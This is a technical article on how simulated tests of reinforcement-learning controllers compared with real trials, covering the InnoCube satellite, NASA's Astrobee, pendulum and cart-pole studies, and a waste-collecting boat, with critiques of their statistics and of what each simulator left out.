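The researchers estimated the satellite's moments of inertia, which determine how strongly it resists being turned, from design drawings, telemetry and calculations. The final values differed from those in the drawings by at most 2.5%. In each simulated episode, the researchers varied each moment of inertia by up to 15%, six times the largest difference.

The orbit came from public tracking data, with its lowest and highest points varied by 5 km and its inclination by 0.03 degrees. Three further angles, which fix the orientation of the orbit and the satellite's place on it, ranged over the full circle. These angles matter because they change the magnetic field around the satellite, whereas a 5 km change in height alters the field by only about 0.2%. A long list of varied parameters can therefore include some that barely test the controller.

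The remaining range concerns the satellite's residual magnetism, which causes the Earth's magnetic field to exert a torque on it. The magnetorquers can cancel most of this torque, and the simulator included a cancellation error of up to 10% per axis for the first controller and up to 25% for its successor.

### What differed after launch

InnoCube was unexpectedly magnetic. To measure this, Djebko and colleagues used telemetry from periods when no actuator was running. They used the equations of motion to calculate how the freely drifting satellite's rotation should change, and a computer adjusted the values for its magnetism and gyroscope bias until the calculations fitted the data. They first checked the method on simulated data with known answers. Later, they switched on the magnetorquers one at a time, and the method recovered about the strength they expected.

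The x-axis result was 0.459 A·m², more than the 0.35 A·m² that one set of magnetorquers can cancel. In a magnetic field of 40 microtesla, a plausible value for this orbit, the full 0.459 A·m² could force a wheel to change speed by about 300 rpm every 100 seconds to hold the satellite still. The team had planned to use a second set of coils but decided against it for safety reasons. One set leaves about 24% of the x-axis magnetism uncancelled, which is outside the first controller's training range of 10% and just inside the later range of 25%. However, the coils' measured strength varied between 0.31 and 0.39 A·m², and at the lower figure 32% would remain, which is outside both ranges.

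The same calculation gave a gyroscope bias of 0.761 °/s on the y axis, about 54 times the standard deviation used in training. Uncorrected, it would have caused a 76-degree error in the attitude estimate after 100 seconds. This bias is consistent with the vacuum-chamber recordings, because a standard deviation measures variation around the average and excludes any fixed offset. To remove the offset, the team used the new value to calibrate all gyroscope data before the controller used them, so the controller only had to handle the remaining error.

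The operators also tightened the safety limits after launch. The table compares the main differences with what the simulator had assumed.

| | In the first controller's training | In orbit | How the team dealt with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncancelled magnetism, x axis | up to 10% | about 24% | widened the range to 25% for the second controller |
| Gyroscope bias, y axis | 0.014 °/s standard deviation | 0.761 °/s | corrected the data before the controller used them |
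| Highest wheel speed (x, y, z) | 16,400 rpm on each | 1,000, 1,000 and 500 rpm; later 1,500, 1,500 and 700 | cut off excessive commands, then retrained |
| Highest wheel acceleration | 336 rpm per second | 50, later 100 rpm per second | cut off excessive commands, then retrained |
| Highest rotation rate | no limit | 20 °/s per axis | shut the controller down above the limit, then retrained |
| Wheel faults | none | false speed readings, ignored commands, late starts | left uncorrected |

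The wheel speed limits also restrict how fast the satellite can rotate. If the satellite and its wheels start at rest, a wheel at 1,000 rpm can turn the satellite at only about 8 °/s around the x or y axis, and a wheel at 500 rpm can turn it at about 17 °/s around z, where its inertia is lowest. The initial wheel speed limits therefore made it hard for even a poor controller to reach 20 °/s. The relaxed limit of 700 rpm allows about 24 °/s around z, so the controller then had to avoid turning the satellite too fast.

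### The first manoeuvre

Djebko and colleagues decided to fly the first controller anyway. It had learned to use the wheels and the magnetorquers together, but managing wheel speed took over 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes), and the satellite was in contact with the ground for at most about 12 minutes at a time, so they used only the part of the network that commands the wheels.

The satellite had to turn by about 149 degrees and was already rotating at up to 2.3 °/s, although every training episode had started without rotation. It came within 1 degree of the target on all three axes after 114 seconds. Over the next 276 seconds, the average errors were 0.20 degrees in yaw, 0.44 degrees in pitch and almost zero in roll. The controller coped with the limits, at least on this manoeuvre, even though it had been trained with wheels that accelerate up to seven times as fast.

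The test included far too few manoeuvres to show that operators can rely on artificial intelligence in safety-critical space missions, although the University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) says it showed this. Djebko and colleagues describe 16 manoeuvres under learned control, all of which reached the target: the first one, single ones on 8 and 13 December, six on 15 December and seven on 17 December. The 13 in the two longer series were not random draws, and six of them were the same turn. Even if all 13 had been independent random draws, 13 successes would be compatible with a failure probability of 21%.

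### Simulation against orbit

Before the December flights, the team trained the controller further with the new limits, starting rotation rates of up to 5 °/s and a penalty for turning faster than 10 °/s. The flight on 13 December still began outside the new range, with the satellite rotating at 6.2 °/s around z, and the controller settled it in 58 seconds.

For the two series, the researchers simulated each manoeuvre from the attitude and rotation rate recorded in orbit. They counted a manoeuvre as settled once all three errors stayed below 1 degree for at least 15 seconds.

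| Seconds to settle, by manoeuvre | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December, in orbit | 98 | 78 | 102 | 52 | 124 | 66 | – |
| 15 December, simulated | 26 | 96 | 48 | 38 | 50 | 44 | – |
| 17 December, in orbit | 44 | 92 | 66 | 44 | 96 | 74 | 44 |
| 17 December, simulated | 14 | 38 | 38 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 36 |

The satellite was slower than the simulation in 12 of 13 cases. Manoeuvres 2 to 7 on 17 December repeated the same 120-degree turn, which took 36 to 38 seconds in simulation and 44 to 96 seconds on the real satellite. The simulation therefore underestimated both the average time and the variation.

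Djebko and colleagues base their assessment on the errors after settling, which were similar in simulation and in orbit. They argue that unmodelled disturbances and timing uncertainties affect the turn itself too strongly for a fair comparison from so few flights. This is reasonable for comparing two controllers, but it leaves out the part of the manoeuvre that the simulator predicted badly. Measuring only from the moment the error falls below 1 degree also favours small errors. If the pass criterion had been to settle within 60 seconds, the success rate would have been 12 out of 13 in simulation and 4 out of 13 in orbit.

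The wheels explain at least some of the delay. They are unreliable below about 350 rpm. On 15 December a speed reading jumped by about 185 rpm although the satellite's motion showed no change. On 8 December the x wheel twice did not respond to commands for several seconds and then responded abruptly, which delayed settling. A wheel could also take up to 20 seconds to respond after being switched on.

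The team knew before launch that low speeds were a problem and had designed the controller to keep the wheels out of that range. Later changes worked against this. With a limit of 700 rpm, the z wheel is unreliable over half its permitted range, and the second controller's training started every episode with the wheels at 0 rpm. The simulator therefore sampled low speeds in every episode, but it modelled the wheels as working perfectly there. Exposing the fault would have required a model of how the wheels fail, not a wider range of starting speeds.

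A bench test can find some of these problems on the ground. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control* (El Hariry, Cini and colleagues, 2025) describes controllers trained with random delays of 0.5 to 1 second between command and response. It then reports tens of tests in which the onboard computer and attitude-control hardware of the satellite ArgoMoon controlled a simulated spacecraft. The paper attributes the controllers' good performance on this hardware to the random delays. It also simulates a wheel that produces no torque, but it treats the failure as permanent and uses a specialised controller for each case, whereas InnoCube's wheels stopped responding without warning and then recovered.

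Djebko and colleagues chose not to add the wheel faults to their simulator after the first flights, because they wanted to show that the controller could adapt to conditions it had not been trained for. The flights support that claim for these particular faults, but they do not show how large a delay or how long a stall the controller could tolerate. A simulation that included the faults could measure those limits.

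### What the gyroscope could not show

InnoCube has no star tracker, and its Sun sensors and magnetometer did not yet give a continuous, accurate attitude. In the experiments, the satellite therefore calculated its attitude only by adding up gyroscope readings. For most manoeuvres in the two series, the operators set the current estimate to a chosen attitude and commanded a turn from there.

All the pointing errors are therefore differences between the target and the satellite's own estimate of its attitude. A remaining bias of 0.01 °/s would turn the real satellite by 2.8 degrees during the 276 seconds after the first manoeuvre, while the telemetry could still show errors below 1 degree. The researchers advise reading the first manoeuvre's errors qualitatively for this reason. For the same reason, the flights could not test the most carefully measured part of the simulation. The team would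 need a second, independent measurement of attitude to find out how far a constant gyroscope bias misdirects the satellite.

The satellite's conventional controller had the same limitation. It settled within 1 degree in 5 of 13 manoeuvres, and all 13 succeeded when the researchers relaxed the threshold to 1.8 degrees for one series and 2 degrees for the other. These results are little evidence about learned control in general, because engineers had tuned the conventional controller for a mission that needs an accuracy of 17 degrees at most. Djebko and colleagues do not claim to have compared the best version of each type of controller.

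### The safety monitor

A fast spin could bend InnoCube's four flexible antennas or interrupt its radio link, so the team added a two-part safeguard they call a Safety Cage. One part caps wheel speed and torque. The other runs separately from the controller, compares the telemetry with limits set by the operators, and switches the controller off if the satellite exceeds one. The satellite then drifts without commands until an operator resets it. It can drift without running out of power because the solar panels on its four long sides generate more power than it uses, even while it tumbles.

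The monitor never had to intervene. If it had, the satellite would probably have survived but the manoeuvre would have failed. The monitor also relies on the satellite's own measurements. It can detect a fast spin but would not detect the slow drift from a small gyroscope bias.

### A free-flying robot on the space station

Five months before the InnoCube test, a learned controller flew NASA's Astrobee robot inside the International Space Station. Astrobee is a cube, 30 cm on a side, that moves through the cabin with electric fans. Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, trained a network to command the robot's force and torque.

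They varied the target position, the target orientation and the robot's mass. They varied the mass because they did not know whether the robot would carry a payload during the test. In training, the mass differed from its normal 9.1 kg by up to 1.5 kg, and on the ground they tested the robot with and without a robotic arm. They also ran batches of 10,000 simulated manoeuvres, counting each as a success if the robot came within 10 cm and 20 degrees of its target. The controller that later flew succeeded in 92.0% of manoeuvres at normal mass, 91.9% when the mass varied by up to 2 kg, and 89.2% when it ranged from almost zero to double the normal value. Since about 8% failed even at normal mass, most of the failures must have been caused by something other than the variation in mass.

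*Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes the flight on 27 May 2025. In about seven minutes, the robot undocked, turned 20 degrees each way, moved half a metre and tried twice to dock. When undocking, it stopped short of the half-metre target but within the tolerance. During the first docking attempt, its position error exceeded the permitted limit, and the software automatically switched to the standard controller, which held the robot in place. An operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded.

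One failure in eight manoeuvres is compatible with the simulated success rate of 92%, since a controller with that rate would fail at least once in eight independent attempts almost half the time. The result is also compatible with a much worse controller, because the 95% interval for the failure probability runs from 0.3% to 53%.

Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause of the failure from the data, but they suspect that the robot misjudged its position because the station was moving. The simulated manoeuvres varied the robot's destination and mass, but errors in its position estimate do not appear among the varied quantities. If the suspicion is right, the 92% carried no information about the failure.

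## Pendulum controllers: deciding which disturbances to include

The simulations of InnoCube and Astrobee left out the wheel faults and, apparently, the position errors that mattered in orbit. Engineers have to decide which disturbances to add to a test, and a single choice can determine how two controllers compare. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Control for Disturbance Rejection in a Nonlinear Dynamic System*, Hill (2024) tested a learned controller and a conventional one on a simulated pendulum with and without one disturbance.

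### Three disturbances on a flexible pendulum

The pendulum is a flexible 32 cm beam standing on a cart. The controller keeps it upright by pushing the cart back and forth. The conventional controller is a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, a PID controller without the term for accumulated error. The learned controller is a neural network. At every step of 0.01 seconds, the reward function subtracts the weighted squares of the cart's position and velocity, the pendulum's angles and rotation rates, and the force. A perfect run scores zero, and a deviation ten times as large lowers the score by a hundred times as much.

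Hill disturbed the cart's velocity and the rotation rates at the pendulum's middle and tip. Each disturbance follows its own Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random quantity that wanders but is pulled back towards an average. In a short time dt, its value y changes by

dy = κ(μ − y) dt + σ dW,

where μ is the average (zero here), κ sets the strength of the pull, and σ scales the random Gaussian step dW. The value forgets its past over a time of roughly 1/κ, and its long-run standard deviation is σ/√(2κ).

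| Disturbed quantity | κ | σ | Memory (1/κ) | Long-run standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart velocity | 0.01 | 0.1 m/s | 100 s | 0.71 m/s |
| Rotation rates, middle and tip | 10 | 1 °/s | 0.1 s | 0.22 °/s |

The disturbances on the rotation rates therefore act like noise. The disturbance on the cart acts much like a constant bias within a short run, because the pull towards zero removes only about 10% of a deviation in ten seconds.

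Before each run, Hill also drew five stiffness and damping coefficients from Gaussian distributions and took the absolute value of any negative draw. The paper gives their "covariance" as 50% of the nominal value. If this means the standard deviation, about 11% of runs include at least one negative draw. If it means the variance, the smallest damping coefficients have a standard deviation 22 times their nominal value instead of half of it.

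Hill ran 10,000 simulations of each controller with all three disturbances and another 10,000 without the one on the cart.

| Mean reward (standard deviation) | PD controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Without the cart disturbance | −111.72 (183.52) | −63.83 (61.12) |
| With the cart disturbance | −79,005.72 (132,957.99) | −212.35 (105.79) |

The PD controller's average penalty is 1.75 times the learned controller's without the cart disturbance and 372 times with it. In real use, the ratio would depend on how often such a disturbance occurs. If it affected one run in 100, the average penalties would be about 901 for the PD controller and 65 for the learned controller. At one run in 1,000, they would be about 191 and 64.

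### Why a mean reward needs a failure count

The PD controller's rewards must have a long tail of very bad runs, because their standard deviation of 132,957.99 is much larger than the average penalty and no run can score above zero. If the rewards were spread symmetrically, runs one standard deviation better than the mean would score about +54,000. For example, 26% of runs at about −302,800 and the rest near zero would produce the published mean and standard deviation. In that case, the controller would have done well in about three quarters of the runs, and no run would have scored near the mean.

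Hill attributes the spread to many runs in which the pendulum's rotation rates reached a software limit of 10⁹, which triggers a reward of −10 million. But two runs with that total would give a standard deviation of at least 140,000, which is higher than the reported value, so at most one of the 10,000 runs can have received it. Either the totals included the penalty in a reduced form, or far fewer runs reached the limit. The number of failures cannot be calculated from the published figures.

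The programmer also chooses the size of such a penalty. One failed run scored at −10 million lowers the mean of 10,000 runs by 1,000, whereas the same failure scored at −100,000 would lower it by 10, although the failure count would be one in both cases.

The learned controller's small standard deviation is more informative because it rules out any run below about −10,800. No run can therefore have received the full penalty, and by the zero-failure bound, the chance of a full penalty is below 0.03% under these conditions. However, a pendulum can fall over long before its rotation rates reach 10⁹. It would be more useful to count every run in which the pendulum leans by more than, say, 15 degrees, Hill's limit for the range in which the system behaves almost linearly.

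Reporting quantiles of the penalty would also help. The median describes a typical run, and the 95th or 99th percentile shows how bad the bad runs are. In the example with 26% disastrous runs, the median penalty is near zero and the 95th percentile is about 302,800. For safety-critical tasks, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends also reporting worst-case and tail measures, such as the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss among the worst runs (for example, the worst 5%).

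### Realism and equal preparation

Hill does not derive the cart disturbance from a measurement or a physical cause, and leaves "realistic disturbances" to future work. The disturbance may be very strong, because the simulator adds its current value to the cart's velocity at each time step. If these additions accumulate, a disturbance of 0.1 m/s, added 100 times a second, accelerates the cart at 10 m/s², about the same as gravity. The controller can also change the force 100 times a second with no limit on the size of the change, which Hill acknowledges is unrealistic.

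The network trained with the disturbances, but the paper does not give the PD controller's settings or explain how they were chosen. The result therefore does not show whether PD control is unsuited to this disturbance or whether better settings would have worked. A PID controller would have been a useful third candidate, because its accumulated-error term is the standard remedy for a slowly varying disturbance.

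Unequal preparation is common in such comparisons. Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) examined it for simulated quadrotors (four-rotor drones) in *Leveling the Playing Field*. They used an automatic search to tune a conventional controller for the same reward and flight paths they used to train a network. The difference between the two was much smaller than earlier studies had claimed. On a plain quadrotor, the network scored 14.20 out of 15 and the conventional controller 13.45. With an arm attached, the conventional controller scored slightly higher, at 13.79 against 13.62.

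They then tested controllers with motors that respond with a lag and have limited thrust. A network trained with these motor effects scored 13.05, but one trained without them scored only 2.94. The conventional controller scored 12.60 when tuned with the effects and 12.71 when tuned without them. Whether the network outperformed the conventional controller therefore depended on whether its training included the motor effects. Hill's network might also have done much worse if it had been trained without the cart disturbance. The drone results do not imply that retuning would have helped the PD controller, since tuning with realistic motors did not improve the conventional controller's score.

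The type of disturbance can decide which controller performs better, even when both are carefully tuned. In *To Learn or Not to Learn*, Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026) compared learned controllers with model predictive control, which repeatedly uses a model to plan the next commands, on a cart-pole (a rigid pendulum on a cart). For every disturbance, they trained five networks with each of two learning algorithms. The table shows the average cost for the better of the two algorithms, where lower is better.

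| Disturbance | Model predictive control | Learned control | Networks that beat model predictive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on cart velocity | 101.4 | 103.5 | 0 of 5 |
| Random noise on all four states | 88.0 | 93.3 | 0 of 5 |
| Friction and an uneven track | 104.2 | 96.3 | 5 of 5 |

Nobody can predict independent random noise from the cart's motion, so a network gains nothing by training on it. The force from the track, which the planning model left out, depends only on the cart's position and velocity, so a network can learn to compensate for it. A test with only random noise would have favoured model predictive control over learning, and a test with only the track force would have done the reverse.

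### A cart-pole in the laboratory

Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, trained one network to swing a hanging pendulum up and another to balance it, and had a real machine on which to check their simulations. Their first swing-up controller worked in a simulation without noise. On the real cart, it drove the motor voltage from −6.5 to +9.1 V within 0.02 seconds, and a plastic wheel broke after about two seconds. When they later added moderate noise to the simulation, the voltage switched just as violently, so testing with noise before the experiment could have revealed the problem.

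They then smoothed the voltage with a filter and varied the machine's physical parameters in training. To decide which parameters to vary, they ran a sensitivity analysis, which estimates how much each one affects the outcome. They sampled 10,000 combinations, with uncertainties of 1% for the masses and pendulum length, a narrow range for gravity and 50% for everything else. They chose three motor parameters with low to moderate influence: the rotor's inertia, the torque constant and the constant that relates motor speed to voltage. For each training episode, they drew each value uniformly from a range that widened over the first 100 episodes to 5% either side of nominal.

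They chose parameters with limited influence because they trusted their model and wanted to keep the simulated machine close to it. That is reasonable for training, but a tester needs to vary the parameters whose uncertainty most affects the outcome. The analysis also used a pendulum falling without control. A controller can reduce the effects of some parameters and amplify those of others, so the ranking may change when the pendulum is controlled.

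Each controller ran in 100 simulations at each of three noise levels. The clean level had no noise. The moderate level added Gaussian noise of 0.02 to the states and 0.01 to the commands, and the severe level raised these to 0.05 and 0.02. A run succeeded if the pendulum came within 15 degrees of upright at least once within seven seconds, with limits on the cart's position and the speed of motion.

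| Parameters varied in training | Mean reward, clean | Successes, clean | Moderate | Severe | Worked in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, up to 5%, widened gradually | −1,371 | 100 | 100 | 100 | yes |
| All, up to 10%, widened gradually | −1,331 | 100 | 100 | 88 | no |
| All, up to 10% from the start | −1,454 | 100 | 100 | 0 | no |
| None | −1,334 | 100 | 100 | 83 | no |
| Four, up to 10%, widened gradually | −1,329 | 100 | 100 | 88 | no |
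| Four, up to 10% from the start | −915 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| None (second controller) | −1,341 | 100 | 100 | 82 | no |

The zero at the severe level in the third row may be an error, because the same entry includes an average swing-up time of 2.88 seconds.

The controller with the best mean reward never swung the pendulum up, while the one that worked in the laboratory ranked sixth of the seven. The top-ranked controller's runs may have ended early, for example because the cart ran off the track. A run that ends early stops collecting penalties, whereas a pendulum that hangs for seven seconds would collect about 7,000 in penalties.

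The controller's 100 successes at each noise level are compatible with a failure probability of up to about 3%. Because the score never dropped, the test did not show how much noise the controller could take. Xu and Tran could have found this limit by raising the noise until some runs failed. Even then, random noise rarely produces the most damaging sequence of disturbances, so a tester has to search for it.

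As published, the test varied the machine's parameters within margins of only 0.01%, 0.05% and 0.10%, far narrower than the 5% used in training. These figures may be fractions misprinted as percentages, in which case the true margins are 1%, 5% and 10%. The pass criterion was also lenient. It did not require the pendulum to stay up, and it allowed the cart to be up to 0.4 m from the centre, although the training reward treated anything beyond 0.23 m as off the track.

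In the laboratory, the successful controller typically took 15 to 40 seconds to bring the pendulum to a stable upright position. In simulation, it reached the upright region in about two seconds. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the laboratory time includes the hand-over to the balancing controller, but the simulation results did not show that the whole task could take so long. One of the unsuccessful controllers swung the pendulum for 200 seconds without reaching the hand-over region. Five controllers that failed in the laboratory had scored 100 out of 100 at both the clean and moderate levels, so only their scores at the severe level distinguished them from the one that worked. Xu and Tran caution that their evidence comes from a limited set of experiments.

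### Test conditions inside and outside the training range

Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, kept the test conditions fixed and changed how widely the training conditions varied. They compared three learning algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2, on 18 simulated tasks that included pendulums, cart-poles and walking robots. They trained controllers with no variation and with four ranges of variation. The nominal-centred test keeps each parameter close to its nominal value, and the shifted test excludes that central region. The table gives the ranges as multiples of the nominal values.

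| | Mass | Damping | Actuator strength | Friction | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal-centred test | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.50 | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.95–1.05 |
| Shifted test | 0.70–0.85, 1.15–1.30 | 0.50–0.70, 1.50–2.00 | 0.70–0.85, 1.15–1.30 | 0.50–0.70, 1.30–1.50 | 0.85–0.95, 1.05–1.15 |
| Narrow training | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.50 | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.95–1.05 |
| Moderate training | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–1.70 | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–1.40 | 0.90–1.10 |
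| Broad training | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–2.00 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–1.50 | 0.85–1.15 |
| Extensive training | 0.50–1.80 | 0.30–3.00 | 0.50–1.60 | 0.30–2.00 | 0.80–1.20 |

A machine with 1.25 times the nominal mass is outside the training range of a narrowly trained controller but inside that of a broadly trained one. Hamed and colleagues classify the shifted test as partly outside the moderate range. If they drew each machine's five values independently and uniformly, about 1.2% of shifted machines would have all five within that range, so a set of 15 most likely contains none.

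Training ranges that included the test conditions did not reliably produce better controllers. In the shifted test, broad and extensive training did not consistently beat narrow or moderate training. On a task of spinning an object with a finger, narrow training did well even though every shifted machine lay outside its range. In the nominal-centred test, narrow training often improved on training without variation, and wider ranges sometimes lost part of the gain. Hamed and colleagues suggest that wider ranges make the task harder to learn and leave less practice in any one region. With independent uniform draws from the extensive range, all five parameters fall inside the nominal-centred region only about once in 600 episodes, which supports the explanation about practice.

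No algorithm was consistently best. The effect of varying the parameters depended on the task, the algorithm, the training range and the test, so a ranking from one combination may not hold for another. Each test set contained only 15 machines. The researchers ran every controller for ten episodes on each machine, so the 150 episodes cover only 15 sets of physical parameters. The scores are also better than a typical training run would achieve, because the controllers were the best of several runs.

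## A waste-collecting boat: actuator errors in simulation and on the water

Hamed and colleagues tested only simulated machines. An error in the simulator affects every simulated run, so adding runs does not reveal it. Researchers have to repeat the simulated trials on the real machine. Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026) did this in *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, running a learned controller for a small waste-collecting boat through 210 trials in simulation and 210 matching trials on the water.

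The boat is a 36 kg catamaran, 1.35 m long, with a thruster on each hull. It steers by driving the two thrusters differently and catches waste in a net between the hulls. A small neural network receives the distance and direction of the target, the boat's speed forwards and sideways, its rotation rate and the two previous commands. It returns a new command for each thruster, from −1 (full reverse) to 1 (full ahead).

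### A delay missing from the simulator

Batista, Aravecchia and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surface Vehicle Control*, had tested an earlier network on the same boat. In simulation, they ran every combination of seven target distances, 19 directions and three starting speeds, or 399 runs, for each setting of the boat's drag and centre of mass. The success rate stayed near 100% throughout. On the water, however, the boat overshot when it had to turn almost on the spot towards a nearby target.

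Errors in the simulated drag, inertia or thrusters could each have caused this, and the researchers could not tell which from the field data. When they sent commands by hand, the propellers sounded slow to respond, so they connected an oscilloscope to the microcontroller that passes commands to the motors. They found that the microcontroller limits how far a command can change from one update to the next, so going from full reverse to full ahead took about two seconds.

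The simulated thrusters had no such limit, so no choice of targets could have exposed the problem. The researchers had varied the thrust by up to 50% in training, but this does not reproduce a delayed response. *Sim-to-real transfer of active suspension control using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) describes a similar failure in a ground vehicle. One controller switched abruptly between extreme commands, which worked well in simulation but poorly on the real vehicle. The paper concludes that training should include actuator delays.

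### How actuator errors upset a control loop

A thruster loses effectiveness when it produces less thrust than the controller commands, as happened on this boat when a propeller blade broke. If only one side is weak, equal commands to both sides turn the boat, so the controller has to correct constantly. Once the weak thruster's command reaches its limit, the controller cannot correct any further on that side. An upright pendulum, which is unstable without control, may fall over at that point, whereas a boat is more likely to turn too slowly and miss its target.

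Delay can destabilise the control loop by making corrections arrive at the wrong time. If the boat's heading swings from side to side once every four seconds, a correction that arrives two seconds late pushes with the swing instead of against it, so the swing grows. Much shorter delays can also destabilise the loop, because the boat's inertia already makes its heading lag behind the thrust. A delay of τ seconds adds 360° × τ/T of lag to an oscillation with a period of T seconds, so a delay of 0.1 seconds adds 9 degrees to the four-second swing.

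A rate limit causes a delay that depends on the size of the command. If a command oscillates with amplitude A and period T, its steepest slope is 2πA/T. The boat's limit is about 1 unit per second. With a period of two seconds, an oscillation of amplitude 0.1 has a steepest slope of 0.31 and passes through unchanged. At amplitude 1 the slope reaches 3.1, which exceeds the limit. The rate-limited command then rises and falls in straight lines between −0.5 and 0.5 and peaks a third of a second late, a lag of 60 degrees. A control loop can therefore be stable for small errors and oscillate after a large one.

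Yuan and Chen note that the lag increases sharply when the limiter is fully active and can make a system unstable. They add that in aircraft, the lag can cause the pilot's corrections to sustain an oscillation. The satellite InnoCube also flew with slower actuators than its controller had trained with, but its operators knew the limits because they had set them.

### The 14 conditions

Batista and colleagues placed targets 3, 6 and 9 m away in five directions, up to 30 degrees to either side, to match the camera's field of view. They used all 15 targets in each of 14 conditions, one without deliberate perturbations and 13 with the perturbations listed below.

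- **Delay:** the network received the boat's position and motion 100 milliseconds late.
- **Missing rate limit:** a second network, trained without the rate limit, controlled the boat. The researchers tested it with and without the 100-millisecond delay.
- **Weak thruster:** software reduced the right thruster's command by 10%, 30% or 50%.
- **Load:** on the water, the boat carried 5.2 kg, placed 10 or 20 cm to the right of centre. In simulation, the researchers raised its mass to 41.25 kg, moved its centre of gravity by 10 or 20 cm, and increased one drag coefficient by 50% or 100%.
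- **Target noise:** the target's position in the camera image shifted by up to 5, 25 or 50 pixels, with a new shift twice a second.
- **Combinations:** the moderate one joined the smallest thruster loss, load and noise. The strong one joined the 30% thruster loss with the largest load and noise.

The researchers measured some of these quantities and chose others. The rate limit comes from the microcontroller's output. Detection errors in the field stayed within 10 pixels, and the strongest noise tested is about five times that. The researchers chose the perturbations to represent typical difficulties of collecting waste, but did not base the thruster and load levels on records of how often thrusters weaken or how full nets become.

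Several levels were well outside the training ranges, which were up to 10% for thrust and up to 5 cm for the centre of mass. Training also included random forces of up to 0.3 N to imitate wind and currents. On the day of the later search missions, the unpowered boat drifted at up to 0.29 m/s. Given the boat's drag coefficient, wind alone would have to exert about 1.5 N to push it that fast, five times the training limit. Part of the drift may have come from the current, which can carry the boat along without exerting such a force.

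The load conditions match less closely than the others. Placing 5.2 kg 10 cm off centre moves the whole boat's centre of gravity by only 1.3 cm, but the simulated centre of gravity moved by 10 cm. If the published figures refer to the whole boat, the simulated shift was about eight times too large. The weak-thruster trials match well because software reduced the command both in simulation and on the water, but they do not show whether a broken propeller would behave the same way. These trials also did not use the camera. A program calculated where each target would appear and added the same kind of noise in both settings.

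### Results in simulation and on the water

A run succeeded if the boat was within 15 cm of the target when the two first drew level. This limit is conservative because the net can catch waste up to 30 cm away. Control effort in the table is the sum of the thruster commands per metre of distance to the target. Extra rotation is how far the boat turned beyond what it needed to face the target. Both are averages over the 15 targets.

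| Condition | Targets reached, simulated | Targets reached, field | Effort, simulated | Effort, field | Extra rotation, simulated | Extra rotation, field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 15 | 15 | 32.5 | 32.9 | 12° | 10° |
| Delay | 15 | 15 | 31.3 | 32.9 | 18° | 12° |
| Trained without rate limit | 14 | 11 | 58.5 | 64.4 | 127° | 123° |
| Trained without rate limit, delay | 10 | 9 | 60.4 | 64.0 | 132° | 118° |
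| Right thruster −10% | 15 | 15 | 34.6 | 34.8 | 11° | 13° |
| Right thruster −30% | 15 | 15 | 40.6 | 40.2 | 12° | 13° |
| Right thruster −50% | 15 | 14 | 52.2 | 53.1 | 18° | 18° |
| Load at 10 cm | 15 | 15 | 35.6 | 41.0 | 14° | 16° |
| Load at 20 cm | 15 | 15 | 39.1 | 42.1 | 19° | 14° |
| Noise, 5 pixels | 15 | 15 | 32.8 | 34.0 | 16° | 11° |
| Noise, 25 pixels | 15 | 15 | 32.7 | 35.1 | 22° | 17° |
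| Noise, 50 pixels | 15 | 15 | 32.5 | 33.6 | 29° | 21° |
| Moderate combination | 15 | 15 | 38.6 | 45.6 | 19° | 19° |
| Strong combination | 15 | 15 | 57.1 | 54.9 | 60° | 36° |

Counting simulation and field separately, there were 28 experiments, and the boat reached every target in 23 of them. In four of the other five, the boat used the network trained without the rate limit and zigzagged towards its targets. In the fifth, on the water with the right thruster at half command, it missed one target on the first pass. It needed a sharp clockwise turn, for which the right thruster has to run in reverse, but even at the largest command the thruster could produce only 1 N. The boat then turned round and reached the target, but the success criterion does not count a second pass.

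The counts of targets reached are small, so they are weaker evidence about the rate limit than the other measurements. On the water and without the delay, the properly trained network reached 15 targets and the other network reached 11. If both were equally prone to fail, all four failures would fall on the second network by chance one time in 16. The extra rotation is much stronger evidence, because it increased about twelvefold on the water and tenfold in simulation. The 100-millisecond delay had little effect by itself. At its operating speed of 0.5 m/s, the boat travels only 5 cm in that time.

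For the properly trained network, the simulation predicted most of the field results closely. The boat's average miss distance was 2 to 4 cm in simulation and 4 to 8 cm on the water, and its positioning system is accurate to about 2 cm. Average travel times differed by at most 0.1 seconds per metre. Effort differed most in the moderate combination (18% higher on the water) and with the load at 10 cm (15% higher). Batista and colleagues attribute the differences under load to drag and shifts in the centre of mass that the simulator did not reproduce. In the strong combination, the simulation overestimated the extra rotation, giving 60 degrees against 36 on the water.

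These comparisons leave out some of the disagreement between individual runs. Batista and colleagues define the gap between simulation and field as the average absolute difference over matched experiments, but their published gaps equal the differences between the 15-target averages. A target that was harder in simulation can therefore cancel out one that was harder on the water. The controller trained with the delay but no rate limit failed in five simulated runs and six field runs. The simulated and field outcomes could have disagreed for as few as one or as many as 11 of the 15 targets, depending on how many targets failed in both.

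*SO-101 Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, pairs simulated runs with real ones and compares their outcomes. The outcomes agreed in 56 to 91% of pairs, depending on the controller. The robot succeeded only in simulation in 57 pairs and only in reality in 10, so the higher success rate in simulation was unlikely to be due to chance.

### The value and limits of matched trials

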